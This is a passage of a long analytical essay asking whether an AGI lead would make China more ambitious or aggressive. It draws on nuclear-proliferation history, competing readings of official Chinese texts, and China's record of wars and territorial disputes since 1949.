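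The United States didn't relax either. It demobilised most of its army but took on commitments that its remaining troops could not have defended, and it spent the savings on rebuilding Western Europe. James Forrestal, the defence secretary, called this a "calculated risk" that the bomb helped to cover. American leaders also felt remarkably insecure despite their strong position, partly because they expected other countries to get the bomb too.

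American restraint while the United States alone had nuclear weapons is some evidence against the assumption that a state with a monopoly would rush to conquer its rivals. But if China alone had AGI, it might face fewer practical obstacles than Truman did, and American restraint may have been partly due to a democratic public that was tired of war. The episode is better evidence that a dominant state can still feel threatened, since American officials were already worried about rivals that had not yet caught up.

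### Britain after 1955

Bell's most detailed test case is Britain, which had a strong navy and an American protector and so seemed to need the bomb less than most states. Britain tested a weapon in 1952 but had no bomber that could carry one to the Soviet Union until 1955, so Bell looks for changes from that year.

The clearest change was that Britain's armed forces shrank, from between 800,000 and 850,000 people in the early 1950s to 520,000 in 1960. Britain still kept all its alliances, but offered its allies nuclear strikes in place of troops. *Independence and Status*, the chapter on Britain in Bell's book, gives an example from 1957. When the Australian prime minister learned that British forces in Malaya would shrink from 20,000 to 11,000, he was mollified by a plan to send three squadrons of nuclear bombers in an emergency.

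Britain also became more willing to defy the United States. When Iran nationalised the British-owned oil industry in 1951, British forces were prepared to seize the Abadan refinery within twelve hours of an order, but the cabinet dropped the plan because the United States objected. Britain deferred to the Americans in two other Middle Eastern disputes before 1955. In the four disputes Bell examines from 1955 onwards, including the 1956 attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal, Britain used force with little regard for American wishes.

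Bell finds no increase in aggression or expansion. Britain acquired no new rivals, and it averaged 2.6 militarised disputes a year in the decade before 1955 (about 26 in total) and 2.3 in the decade after (about 23). But if disputes occurred at random at this rate, two ten-year totals would often differ by about seven, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate increase.

Michael Cohen, another political scientist, rejected Bell's reading in *Correspondence* (2016). He objected that the six categories overlap and are very hard to tell apart from aggression in practice. He also argued that Bell's own evidence shows that the bomb led Britain to authorise aggression, at least for limited aims and in the short term.

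In the 2021 book, Bell classes Britain's attack on Egypt at Suez as steadfastness because Britain was defending the status quo, which Egypt had upset by nationalising the canal. This is consistent with Bell's definitions, but it makes the label depend on whose version of the status quo one accepts. Beijing says that Taiwan already belongs to China and would describe an invasion as a defence of its territory. Such a war could therefore be classed as steadfastness under Bell's theory, so a prediction that China would be steadfast would do little to reassure countries that might have to fight it.

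The historian Hal Brands raised a more basic problem when reviewing Bell's article in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). Bell shows that British leaders wanted the bomb for greater independence and acted more independently once they had it, but not that it influenced their decisions in the particular crises. There is good reason to doubt that it did at Suez. France and Israel attacked Egypt alongside Britain, though neither had nuclear weapons at the time. Britain then withdrew under American financial pressure, which its bombs could not counter. Overall, the British case is strong evidence that a new weapon can replace soldiers, but weak evidence that it makes a government bolder.

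### Counting disputes

Other researchers have looked for patterns across all nuclear states. They mostly use records of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, Michael Horowitz (2009) found that states new to nuclear weapons were more likely to respond to a military challenge with military action, and that this tendency faded over the years. Cohen has argued that leaders take risks with a new arsenal until a crisis frightens them. If both are right, the years just after acquisition are the most dangerous. But Horowitz's result is mainly about how disputes escalate, and it is weaker evidence on whether new nuclear states start more of them.

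Robert Rauchhaus, also writing in 2009, compared pairs of states year by year. He found that pairs of nuclear states were far less likely to go to war with each other than other pairs, while pairs with only one nuclear state were more prone to conflict. Bell and Nicholas Miller later pointed out that Rauchhaus's estimates implied war between two nuclear states was some 2.7 million times less likely. An effect that large is hard to believe and probably reflects how few such wars there are. Using different methods, Bell and Miller found no significant reduction in war. They still found more low-level conflict between nuclear and non-nuclear states, apparently because nuclear states got into disputes with countries they had never quarrelled with before, which in Bell's terms is expansion.

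*Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, a more recent analysis by Suh, found that nuclear states are on average no more likely than others to start militarised disputes, and less likely to be involved in them at all, even against other nuclear states. Suh suggests that a nuclear threat is more believable when a state is defending its own territory than when it is trying to keep something it has just seized.

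All of these studies have the same weaknesses. Only ten states have had the bomb, and two of them were superpowers that would have had disputes all over the world even without it. Governments often seek nuclear weapons because they expect conflict, so a later rise in disputes may come from the conflict they expected rather than from the weapons. Results can also depend on the date a researcher chooses for acquisition, which for Pakistan could be the late 1980s or its first open test in 1998.

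Averages can also hide large differences between states. If the bomb made Pakistan more aggressive and another state less so, a study might find no average effect, which wouldn't help predict what either state would do next. The statistics are decent evidence that nuclear weapons don't reliably make their owners much more aggressive, but they can't establish much beyond that.

### What Americans expected of a nuclear China

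In 1963, American intelligence agencies tried to predict how nuclear weapons would change Chinese foreign policy. In one paragraph of their joint estimate, they judged major changes unlikely. In the next, they predicted that the Chinese would feel much stronger and that their policy would "probably become more assertive". Bell notes that a senior intelligence official added a footnote calling the two statements "somewhat inconsistent". Forecasters now disagree about China and AGI in much the same way.

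The pessimists could point to China's wars against the United States in Korea and against India in the Himalayas. They could also point to Mao Zedong's 1957 remark to other communist leaders that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. Officials also worried that India, Japan and others would want their own bombs. Francis Gavin's *Blasts from the Past* (2004) compares the alarm about Mao's China to later fears of "rogue states".

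In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000/2001), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to reconstruct the American debate over a preventive strike on China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy was among the most alarmed. In July 1963 he instructed Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a nuclear test ban in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop the programme or tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also considered air strikes, covert sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

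Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack. He expected China to have a small and vulnerable force for many years and to remain cautious, because the United States could destroy it. He also argued that a strike might miss important facilities and that China could rebuild the ones it hit. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

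This was an example of the commitment problem, in which the United States expected to lose relative power. It waited, as the bargaining model predicts when the shift in power is small. Kennedy expected the bomb to change far more than Robert Johnson did, and he was more willing to consider force. If American leaders came to believe that Chinese AGI would be decisive, they would be reasoning as Kennedy did, and the 1964 decision to wait would be little reassurance that they would wait again.

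### What China did

On the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances, and it called for a world summit to abolish them. China gave up little by making this promise at the time, because its few bombs would have been useless for starting a nuclear war with either superpower. The declaration might also calm its neighbours. China's later conduct is better evidence of its intentions. For decades it is thought to have stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have made a surprise attack slower to prepare and easier to notice.

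China's arsenal also stayed small. Outside experts estimate that it had roughly 200 warheads in the mid-1980s and 290 in 2019. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in the 1960s and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in the 1980s. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb, but it did not deploy a missile that could reach the continental United States until about 1981.

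Contrary to the worst American fears, China didn't use nuclear threats to dominate Asia, and it received President Nixon in Beijing less than eight years after its first nuclear test. It fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it had also gone to war with its neighbours before it had the bomb. The fear that other countries would follow China was better founded, since its test helped push India towards a bomb.

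Bell's theory treats China in 1964 as a rising state with no protector and no serious threat to its territory, so it predicts that China would use the bomb to expand its influence and bolster its allies as well as to stand firm. But Bell concludes that Chinese leaders saw the bomb almost entirely as a way to resist nuclear threats, which is closer to what the theory of the nuclear revolution predicts. China's nuclear help for Pakistan is an exception, which Bell counts as bolstering an ally.

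China was also probably not safe in 1964. Mao was starting to move factories deep inland because he feared an American or Soviet attack. But if China did face a serious threat, Bell's theory would predict that the bomb made it aggressive, and there is little sign of that apart from the 1969 clash.

### Why the arsenal stayed small

China may have kept few weapons because its leaders thought a few were enough. Mao believed that people rather than technology decided wars, and that China needed the bomb to keep others from bullying it. M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, whom Bell quotes, find that Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping both saw nuclear weapons mainly as a way to deter nuclear attack and coercion. A country with that aim does not need to match a superpower's arsenal.

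Poverty was probably not the main reason China kept its arsenal small. China was recovering from a catastrophic famine when it tested its first bomb, and thousands of warheads with modern missiles would have been a huge burden. But between 1990 and 2019 its economy grew more than tenfold, while its number of warheads rose by only about a quarter, by the usual estimates.

Technical limits explain the low quality of China's nuclear force better than they explain its small size. China's early missiles used liquid fuel and took a long time to prepare for launch, and its first missile submarine is not known to have made a deterrent patrol. But China could build a hydrogen bomb, so it could have built many more warheads. It stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons by about 1990. Independent estimates suggest that it already had enough material by then for several hundred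 more warheads.

China seems to have kept its number of warheads small by choice, particularly after 1990, while poverty and technical problems help explain why the force was so vulnerable. Leaders who wanted only a safe deterrent and faced no obstacles would presumably have made it harder to destroy. But China has expanded its arsenal quickly since about 2020. This could be because Xi has different beliefs from Mao and Deng, or because better American sensors and missile defences mean that China needs more weapons to deter an attack.

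### How far the precedent applies to AI

Some of this record probably applies to AGI. Most nuclear states used the bomb for purposes they already had, and a Chinese government with AGI would probably keep its existing aims too. Nuclear states also faced a delay between showing that the technology worked and being able to use it. Britain took three years, and China took about seventeen to have a missile that could reach the American mainland. AGI might shorten such delays but probably would not remove them.

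The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that nuclear weapons are mainly useful for deterrence. They can't be used to land troops on an island, find a submarine or run a blockade, and using them on a city would destroy what the attacker wanted to rule. AI could help with all three of those military tasks. China already has a nuclear deterrent, so AGI might add the conventional strength that nuclear weapons didn't provide.

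In the 2014 draft, Bell argues that nuclear weapons make aggression easier only if a state adds them to its conventional forces. Britain instead cut troops in favor of nuclear weapons, which left it with less to attack with. AI would be more likely to strengthen China's ships, aircraft and missiles than to replace them, so Britain's lack of aggression is a poor guide to what China would do.

AI could also make China richer and help the party control its citizens. Nuclear weapons did neither, since they used up money and skilled people and did not help Mao against opponents at home. China's restraint after 1964 is therefore only weak evidence of how it would behave if AI did both.

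It is also much harder to know when to stop building AI than when to stop building warheads. A few hundred warheads were enough for Mao's successors because each could destroy a city no matter how many the other side had. The value of conventional forces and economic strength depends mainly on how they compare with a rival's. If AI works the same way, China could not be sure it had enough while the United States was still improving its own.

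## What official Chinese texts say about the country's aims

How much AI would be enough for China depends on what its leaders want to do with it. They publish a great deal about their aims in speeches, party newspapers and government white papers. Some outsiders read these texts as evidence of modest goals, and others as a plan to lead the world.

Much of this writing is propaganda, and whether to believe its peaceful passages is a separate question. But the party also uses the texts to run the country, since officials learn from them what the leadership has decided. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping’s “New Era”* says they are the product of years of drafting and coordination. A new slogan can amount to an instruction. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Recognize and Understand Great Changes of a Century* says that when Xi declared that the world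 faced "great changes unseen in a century", he was alerting the foreign policy bureaucracy to a new assessment of where history was heading. Leaders who often misled readers in such texts would risk confusing their own officials.

### The case for limited aims

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, used about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to work out China's intentions. They drew on People's Daily, the newspaper of the CCP's Central Committee; on speeches by Xi and other senior officials; and on Qiushi, a magazine in which the party explains its policies. They used software to track China's stated goals over time, and they read some of the speeches closely. They concentrated on three expressions:

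- "struggle", which can sound like preparation for conflict abroad
- "the East is rising and the West is declining", which Xi has used since 2021
- "no intention to replace the United States"

"Struggle" refers mostly to domestic problems such as corruption, poverty and governance, according to a reader's summary posted with Sinica Podcast's interview with the authors. The other results are in *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a shorter version of the argument. The phrase about the rising East had appeared in only 32 articles in People's Daily, which prints tens of thousands a year. The authors think the phrase describes a trend rather than a goal, and note that Xi often follows it with a promise not to change or replace the United States.

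Xi referred to the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, and cooperation was the dominant theme. A review of 290 speeches by Xi and the foreign ministers Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, in both Chinese and English, found no wish for China to become a hegemon that could set the world's rules by itself.

Kang and colleagues conclude that China is a status quo power whose aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". They use "unambiguous" to mean that China cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and consistently says so. A September 2011 white paper, published before Xi took power, listed China's core interests, and the list has not changed since.

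They use "enduring" to mean that the main claims are older than the People's Republic. In 1895, for example, the Qing dynasty's negotiator told Japan that Taiwan was a Chinese province and could not be ceded. China's claim to most of the South China Sea appeared on an official map in 1948, when the Communists' enemies, the Nationalists, still governed the mainland.

The claim that China's aims are limited is probably the best argument in the texts for thinking that advanced AI would not make China more ambitious. China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, and *What Does China Want?* finds that its territorial claims either stayed the same or moved towards settlement, although scholars such as Zakaria expect a state's interests to grow with its wealth. China isn't asking for the return of the more than 3.5 million square kilometres that the Qing ruled and the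 People's Republic does not. If a fourteenfold increase in national income left China's aims unchanged, a further increase from AGI might do the same.

However, China's aims are less clear than the study suggests. Zeng, Xiao and Breslin examined 108 articles by Chinese scholars on the country's core interests and found that the scholars disagreed about what those interests were and how to protect them. The government may be more certain than the scholars, but its categories can be interpreted broadly. For example, a country that treats development as a core interest could decide that it needs a navy in the Indian Ocean to guard its oil imports.

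China's territorial claims have also changed over time. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would help Korea become independent of Japan, and that the same applied to Taiwan. Beijing first formally claimed the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls, in 1971. Long-standing aims can still be ambitious. Statecraft & Strategy's *The CCP's Pursuit of Global Power* (2026), by Jonah Reisboard and Peter Mattis, argues that the party has had global ambitions from the start, citing Mao's wish to make China the world's largest steel producer and his dispute with Stalin over which country should lead world communism.

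Whether China's aims are limited depends partly on whether one counts Taiwan as Chinese territory. Kang and colleagues place it among the territories that the rest of the world has agreed, at least diplomatically, are Chinese, so they can call China a status quo power even though it wants to take over the island. Many governments, including the American one, have only acknowledged or taken note of Beijing's claim. Even if China has exactly the aims the study describes, it could still want military dominance over Taiwan.

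China could also want to dominate East Asia without wanting to replace the United States globally. Mastro (2018) believes Chinese leaders when they say they don't want to take America's place at the top of the international system, but thinks they want to push American forces out of the Indo-Pacific and become the region's strongest power. The study looked for a stated wish to set global rules alone, so it would not detect that regional ambition.

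### The case for a plan to displace the United States

In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi used the same kinds of text to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Doshi, a political scientist who later worked on China policy in President Biden's National Security Council, argues that Beijing has tried since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States, first in Asia and then worldwide.

He collected party congress reports, leaders' memoirs and internal speeches from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and ranked them by authority. Leaders' addresses to party bodies come near the top because officials must act on them. Articles by scholars come near the bottom because the scholars may be trying to influence policy without knowing what it is. He can therefore give one sentence in a congress report more weight than hundreds of newspaper articles.

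No single document sets out the whole strategy, so Doshi assembles it from many. He also looks for evidence outside the texts. To conclude that China has a grand strategy, he wants to see a consistent idea of how its means serve its ends, institutions that can coordinate them, and behaviour that fits the idea. He pays most attention to moments when the party changed a standard phrase:

| Period | Events that changed Beijing's view | Wording | Strategy Doshi infers |
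|---|---|---|---|
| From 1989 | Western reaction to the Tiananmen killings, American victory in the Gulf War, Soviet collapse | "Hide capabilities and bide time" | Weaken America's power over China without provoking it |
| From 2008 | The global financial crisis | "Actively accomplish something" | Build China's own power over its region |
| From 2016 | Britain's vote to leave the EU, Trump's first election | "Great changes unseen in a century" | Do both worldwide |

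On this reading, the leaders changed their slogans because their estimate of American strength had changed. An essay in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, makes a similar argument about older official terms. It treats "multipolarity" and "the international balance of forces" as euphemisms for China's power relative to America's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"* says that, in the book's account, Chinese leaders adjusted their challenge according to how strong they thought America was.

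If Doshi is right, AGI could enlarge China's aims without any change of leader or ideology. Beijing would judge that the balance of power had moved in its favour and use a new slogan to direct officials to act accordingly. By the same theory, if the United States used AGI to pull far ahead, China might go back to biding its time, at least if it didn't expect the American lead to become permanent.

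Xi's report to the 2017 party congress is good evidence for part of this reading. It set a goal for China to become "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence" by mid-century, with world-class armed forces. *What Does China Want?* finds little mention in Chinese discourse of ambitions for global leadership. Even if such mentions are rare, this one appears in one of the party's most authoritative documents. The goal is ambiguous, since a country can be a leader without being the only one, and influence does not require conquest.

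Others who read Xi's ideas as a strategy disagree about how far it extends. In *What the West fails to grasp about China's strategy*, Tsang (2026) thinks Xi wants China to lead the world by winning over developing countries and taking Taiwan. *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command* (2025) describes a plan to regain primacy in East Asia by 2049, partly by preparing for war and wearing down weaker neighbours with propaganda and legal pressure.

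There are two reasons to doubt Doshi's inferences. China was much richer in 2009 than in 1989 and had more at stake abroad, so even a government that didn't want to displace anyone might have dropped its low profile. And in *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, published in China Leadership Monitor, Michael Swaine finds no conclusive public evidence that Beijing bases its policies on a firm belief in irreversible American decline. If China's leaders are unsure about that decline, their aims probably depend less on their view of American power than Doshi suggests.

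Translation can also make a text sound more aggressive. A Goodreads reviewer objects to "offensive moves" as the translation of a phrase Doshi quotes. The Chinese term comes from the board game Go and refers to a move that takes the initiative, which could be defensive. One disputed translation doesn't refute Doshi's book, but someone who reads thousands of pages for signs of a plan will meet many ambiguous phrases, and repeatedly choosing the more aggressive translation can make the whole body of texts seem more aggressive than it is.

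Doshi's evidence from China's behaviour helps, but it has the same ambiguity. He treats the mines, missiles and submarines that China bought in the 1990s and 2000s as weapons for weakening American power near the Chinese coast, but a state that simply feared an American attack would have bought them too.

The strategy Doshi describes has military, political and economic parts, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. China could displace the United States as the main trading partner and lender of most countries and still be unable to defeat it in a war. So even if he is right about the plan, it doesn't follow that China seeks worldwide military dominance.

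### Objections to counting phrases

In summer 2026, *International Security*, which published the study by Kang, Wong and Chan, printed four letters about it under the heading *Correspondence*. The letters were by Doshi, by Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, by Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, and by Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou. Kang, Wong and Chan replied.

Doshi's letter questions the study's methods. Minran Liu reports in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants* that the criticism is partly about cherry-picked evidence, which makes it easy to mistake a lack of evidence that China wants to dominate Asia for evidence that it doesn't. A government with that aim would have good reason to keep quiet about it. A reader commenting on *What Does China Want?* in the newsletter Pekingnology adds that past empires rarely announced such a goal. Imperial Japan, for instance, said it was building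 a "co-prosperity sphere" against Western imperialism.

The absence of hegemonic claims in official texts may be only weak evidence that China has no hegemonic aims. Suppose a China without such aims would avoid claiming them 95% of the time, and a China with them would do so 85% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely, and then found no such claim, should raise the probability that China has no hegemonic aims from 50% to only about 53%. These figures are invented, but the evidence is weak whenever a government with hegemonic aims would be nearly as likely to avoid claiming them as a government without them.

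Liu thinks the same standard should apply to those who are sure that China wants dominance. They tend to treat China's weapons, its anger at American deployments and even its fear of encirclement as signs of ambition. If no evidence could change their minds, Liu argues, they have assumed the answer. This is a fair criticism of many accounts of China's aims, but Doshi's theory is less open to it than most, because the theory would look wrong if Beijing became convinced that America was in decline and still did nothing new.

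Ghiselli and Hall argue in their letter in the *Correspondence* that counting how often terms appear can miss crucial evidence, because Beijing usually criticizes the United States without naming it. In its May 2025 national security white paper, for example, the government complains that "some countries" have launched tariff, trade and technology wars against China. A search for "the United States" would miss that sentence.

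This could have biased the result about Xi's 176 speeches. Xi is likely to name the United States when he hosts American visitors or speaks at a summit, where politeness is expected, and to use a euphemism when he complains about it. The speeches that name the country would then be friendlier than his speeches as a whole. Other official texts are harsher. *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* (Carothers, 2024) studied 1,776 People's Daily editorials about America from 2004 to 2023 and describes state media as increasingly critical since about 2018.

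But criticizing the United States is different from wanting to dominate other countries, so the euphemisms weaken the finding that cooperation is Xi's main theme much more than the finding that he doesn't call for hegemony. The second finding also rests on a close reading of whole speeches. That reading, though, covered Xi and two foreign ministers, and part of a foreign minister's job is to reassure foreigners. Xi's speeches to the Central Military Commission would be better evidence of military aims, but the party publishes few of them in full.

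Newspaper counts may also exaggerate how inward-looking China is. The University of Kansas' *Official newspaper of China has reduced foreign news coverage* reports that People's Daily has given less space to foreign news under Xi. Most scholars think China's foreign policy became more assertive in the same years. The newspaper's foreign coverage is therefore a poor measure of how much the leaders care about foreign affairs.

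In his speech at the CCP's centenary in July 2021, Xi called for world-class armed forces, described unification with Taiwan as a historic mission, and warned that foreigners who tried to bully China would run into a "great wall of steel". Kang and colleagues correctly observe that he did not call for Chinese hegemony, but they leave out these passages and report that he mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression abroad. The passages could fit either a defensive or an ambitious China, but they matter in any account of its military aims.

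The original article accepts that nobody can know whether China's stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argues that they are at least what China wants its own people to believe. In the *Correspondence*, Gruffydd-Jones objects that the data show what China says it wants, which may not be what it wants, and that the leaders may not believe the stated goals themselves.

However, the texts can be useful even if they aren't sincere. Wong (2022), an early draft by one of the study's authors, analyses more than 10,000 People's Daily articles and argues that official rhetoric makes a foreign dispute sound more important before China escalates it. Wong thinks the government does this to win support at home and reduce opposition. If the pattern is real, the newspaper can help forecast what China will do over the next few weeks or months in an existing dispute. It would be far less useful for forecasting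 aims that the leadership has no reason to prepare the public for yet.

An extract published by Ghiselli's research institute, apparently from his letter with Hall, argues that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, China has become more active and more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown. It cites China's clashes with neighbours as evidence. It also warns that a war over Taiwan would shatter the regional status quo, however old China's claim is.

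This is the most important objection for advanced AI. Kang and colleagues accept that China often bullies its neighbours, but they see this as the pursuit of old claims rather than expansion. Pekingnology, which defends their approach, asks whether greater power has made China willing to use coercion over more issues or only led it to enforce its existing claims more firmly. If enforcement has become firmer, AGI could make China more dangerous to Taiwan and the Philippines without Beijing making new claims or changing its list of core interests. Bell described a similar pattern among states that acquired nuclear weapons.

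### A government worried about its own rule

In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, Scobell and He (2026) mostly side with Kang and colleagues but rely more on policy documents than on counts. They mainly criticize American analysts for measuring China's ships, missiles and factories and then assuming that China will use them for the most ambitious purpose possible. They warn that policies based on this assumption could provoke the hostility they are meant to guard against.

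Scobell and He use the 2025 trade war to show what this approach misses. In April, the United States imposed tariffs of 125% on Chinese goods. On a purely material view, a country so dependent on exports should have given in. China retaliated with its own tariffs and with limits on rare earths, and Washington later backed down. They attribute China's retaliation to its leaders' fear of looking weak before their own people. They are interpreting the episode after the fact, and China's hold over rare earths was itself a material advantage. Still, the episode is a reasonable example of how motives can matter as much as resources.

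The main official text Scobell and He use is *China's National Security in the New Era*, a white paper from May 2025 and China's first public document of its kind. In it, the government calls political security, meaning the authority and rule of the CCP, the core of national security, and describes keeping the party in power and maintaining the socialist system as "the most fundamental thing". Scobell and He conclude that Beijing's intentions are "remarkably parochial and inwardly focused". They think China's leaders feel fairly safe in the short term but fear that the United States will eventually try to break up the country and end party rule.

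A leaked speech also suggests that Xi's worry about the party's survival is sincere. He gave the speech, on ideology, to senior officials in 2013, a few months after becoming party leader. Rudd, in *The World According to Xi Jinping*, describes it as an unfiltered statement of Xi's beliefs. Xi dwelt on the collapse of Soviet communism and on Western efforts to divide China, and warned that regimes often begin to disintegrate in the realm of ideas. An ambitious leader who was only feigning worry about survival would have had less reason to do it in private.

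But other speeches to party insiders are more ambitious. In January 2013 Xi told new members of the Central Committee that socialism would inevitably defeat capitalism, and that the party must lay the foundations for a future in which it would hold the dominant position. Qiushi published a fuller text of the speech only in 2019. In *Even China Isn't Convinced it Can Replace the U.S.*, Weiss quotes Xi's prediction about capitalism and his accusation that the United States is leading an effort to "contain, encircle and suppress" China, but doubts that Beijing believes it can take America's place. Xi could well believe in socialism's eventual victory without having a military plan to bring it about.

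A party that cares most about its own rule may still act aggressively abroad. Scobell and He say that China's outward ambitions tend to extend its domestic priorities, and they stress that the challenge to the United States is real. If the leadership sees American alliances in Asia as part of a campaign against the party, it may want to break those alliances to protect itself. The white paper is also a weak test of ambition because governments nearly always describe their security policies as defensive. China called its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a defensive counterattack.

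On Taiwan, Scobell and He think Washington overestimates China's readiness to invade. In the white paper, Beijing refuses to rule out force but insists it has always worked for "peaceful reunification". They find "peaceful" very misleading, because the policy includes sustained coercion short of war. Beijing would rather wear down Taiwan's will to resist than fight for the island, and they expect it to continue as long as that approach seems to be working.

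AI could change some of the conditions behind this restraint. An invasion would be very risky and might fail, and Scobell and He add that Xi doesn't appear fully confident that the PLA would win. AGI might reduce that uncertainty. But if leaders prefer coercion because a war would devastate people and property they regard as Chinese, better weapons should matter less. The white paper is consistent with both motives.

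Using AGI to tighten control at home might not reassure Chinese leaders. The threat they describe comes from the United States and is years away, so tighter control would only partly remove it. They would also have to believe that an American AGI could not undermine the party, for example by spreading persuasive propaganda inside China. Official texts indicate some of what Chinese leaders fear, but give little sense of how much security would satisfy them.

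### Aims after a leap in power

Official texts are most useful for questions about the present and near future. They show which disputes Beijing treats as non-negotiable, what it wants its officials to work on, and sometimes when it is preparing the public for a confrontation. They are fairly strong evidence that party rule and Taiwan will remain priorities for as long as Xi leads the country. They also give some reason to doubt that today's leaders plan to conquer the world.

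All of these texts come from leaders who face a stronger United States, depend on foreign markets for their economy, and would take a serious risk by using force against Taiwan. They have little reason to write about what they would do without those limits, and they may not have thought about it much. Liu suggests that Beijing itself may not yet know what kind of power China will become, in which case even the party's most secret documents could not show it.

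Even sincere texts can be a poor guide to a country's future aims, as American history shows. In 1936 President Roosevelt said that "we shun political commitments which might entangle us in foreign wars." A researcher who counted phrases in American speeches that year would probably have found an inward-looking country with limited aims. Thirteen years later, the United States had troops in Germany and Japan and had just founded NATO. Roosevelt may have been sincere, because a world war had since changed both America's power and what Americans thought they needed for their safety. AGI might change China's power without the shock of an attack, so the comparison shows only that aims can change quickly.

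China's aims have stayed steady since 2000 while its economy grew fourteenfold, which is some evidence that advanced AI would not change them. But this evidence is weak, because the growth was gradual and China still could not count on defeating the United States in a war over Taiwan. Its leaders have therefore never had to decide what to do without that obstacle.

Scobell and He think that if China absorbed Taiwan, it would most likely redouble its efforts to dominate the South and East China Seas. It might then look further into the Pacific, to the island chain that runs through the Marianas, and try to make the western Pacific a Chinese sphere of influence. The party's repeated promise that it will "never seek hegemony" could change with its circumstances. They call this speculation and say only a major geopolitical upheaval would bring it about. They have Taiwan in mind, but a long Chinese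 lead in AGI might be an upheaval of that size.

Mitter (2021), in *The World China Wants*, observes that forecasts of a future Chinese superpower tend to reveal more about present-day biases than about China. Jeffrey Legro's *What China Will Want* (2007) argues that a rising state's aims depend on its leaders' ideas as well as its power, and that these ideas tend to change when events discredit them and a rival set already has support. If this is right, the debates among Chinese scholars that Zeng and colleagues studied deserve more attention than their low official rank suggests, because a future leadership might take its ideas from them.

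Official texts could also reveal a change in China's aims after it had begun. Beijing might add a new core interest, extend an old one to distant sea lanes, or drop its promise not to replace the United States. Doshi's cases suggest that new wording can follow a large shift in power within a year or so. But the party revises its most authoritative statement of aims only at its congresses, which meet every five years and are next due in 2027. If AGI changed the military balance within months, Chinese leaders might act on new aims before putting them in official texts.

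## How China has used force and pressure since 1949

As China has grown stronger since 1949, it has fought less but put more pressure on its neighbours. It has not gone to war since 1979, but its coast guard now rams Philippine ships, and its air force flies near Taiwan on most days. This record is a rough test of how growing power affects China's behaviour, because the country went from extreme poverty to the world's second-largest economy over the same period. Behaviour abroad might also be the first sign of new aims if Chinese leaders adopted them before announcing them.

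### Wars and clashes

In October 1950, a year after founding the People's Republic, Mao sent troops to fight an American-led army in Korea. Most historians think he feared having American forces on China's border, though some, including Chen Jian, give more weight to his revolutionary ambitions. By China's own count, almost 200,000 of its soldiers died.

In October 1962 China attacked India along their disputed Himalayan border, won within about a month, and then withdrew from most of the land it had captured. India had been setting up posts on land that China also claimed, and Chinese leaders suspected India of trying to weaken their control of Tibet.

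In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River, risking war with a nuclear superpower. The Soviet Union had doubled its infantry divisions in the region and had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2008) concludes that China attacked because its position on the border was weakening.

China's last war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979. Vietnam had just overthrown China's ally, the Khmer Rouge government of Cambodia. Fravel thinks Beijing mainly wanted to deter Vietnam and its Soviet protector from expanding further in Southeast Asia. Chinese troops left after about a month.

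In early 1988 China occupied six reefs in the Spratly Islands, a group in the South China Sea that several countries claim, and killed 64 Vietnamese in a battle over one of the reefs. Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines had taken fifteen reefs and islands there since 1980 while China held none, so Beijing may have feared being shut out. It also had a good opportunity, since the Soviet Union wanted better relations with China and was unlikely to defend Vietnam.

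The deadliest recent clash came in June 2020, when Chinese and Indian troops fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley in the Himalayas. Twenty Indians and, according to Beijing, four Chinese died. Analysts disagree about why Chinese troops moved forward that spring. Some point to new Indian roads near the front line, or to India's 2019 decision to put the region under direct central rule. Others think China saw a chance to gain ground while India was busy with the pandemic.

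China fought its strongest enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union, when it was poor. Weakness did little to stop its leaders from fighting when they thought something vital was in danger, but it limited where they could fight. All of China's large wars were across land borders, and Mao never had the ships to invade Taiwan. A stronger China could fight in more places even if its leaders were no more willing to.

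### Territorial disputes

Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, counted 23 territorial disputes between China and its neighbours from 1949 to 2005. China used force in only six of them and settled 17. An earlier study by Fravel found that China usually made large concessions in these settlements and received less than half of the contested land. For example, China and Tajikistan disputed about 28,000 square kilometres, and China received roughly 1,000.

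China used force 16 times in the six violent disputes. Fourteen of these episodes began before 1990, two in the 1990s, and none between 2000 and 2005, when China was much stronger. Altogether, China seized less than 3% of the territory it had contested. It had used force in four of the six disputes still open in 2005: Taiwan, the Indian border, the Spratlys, and the Paracels, another island group in the South China Sea.

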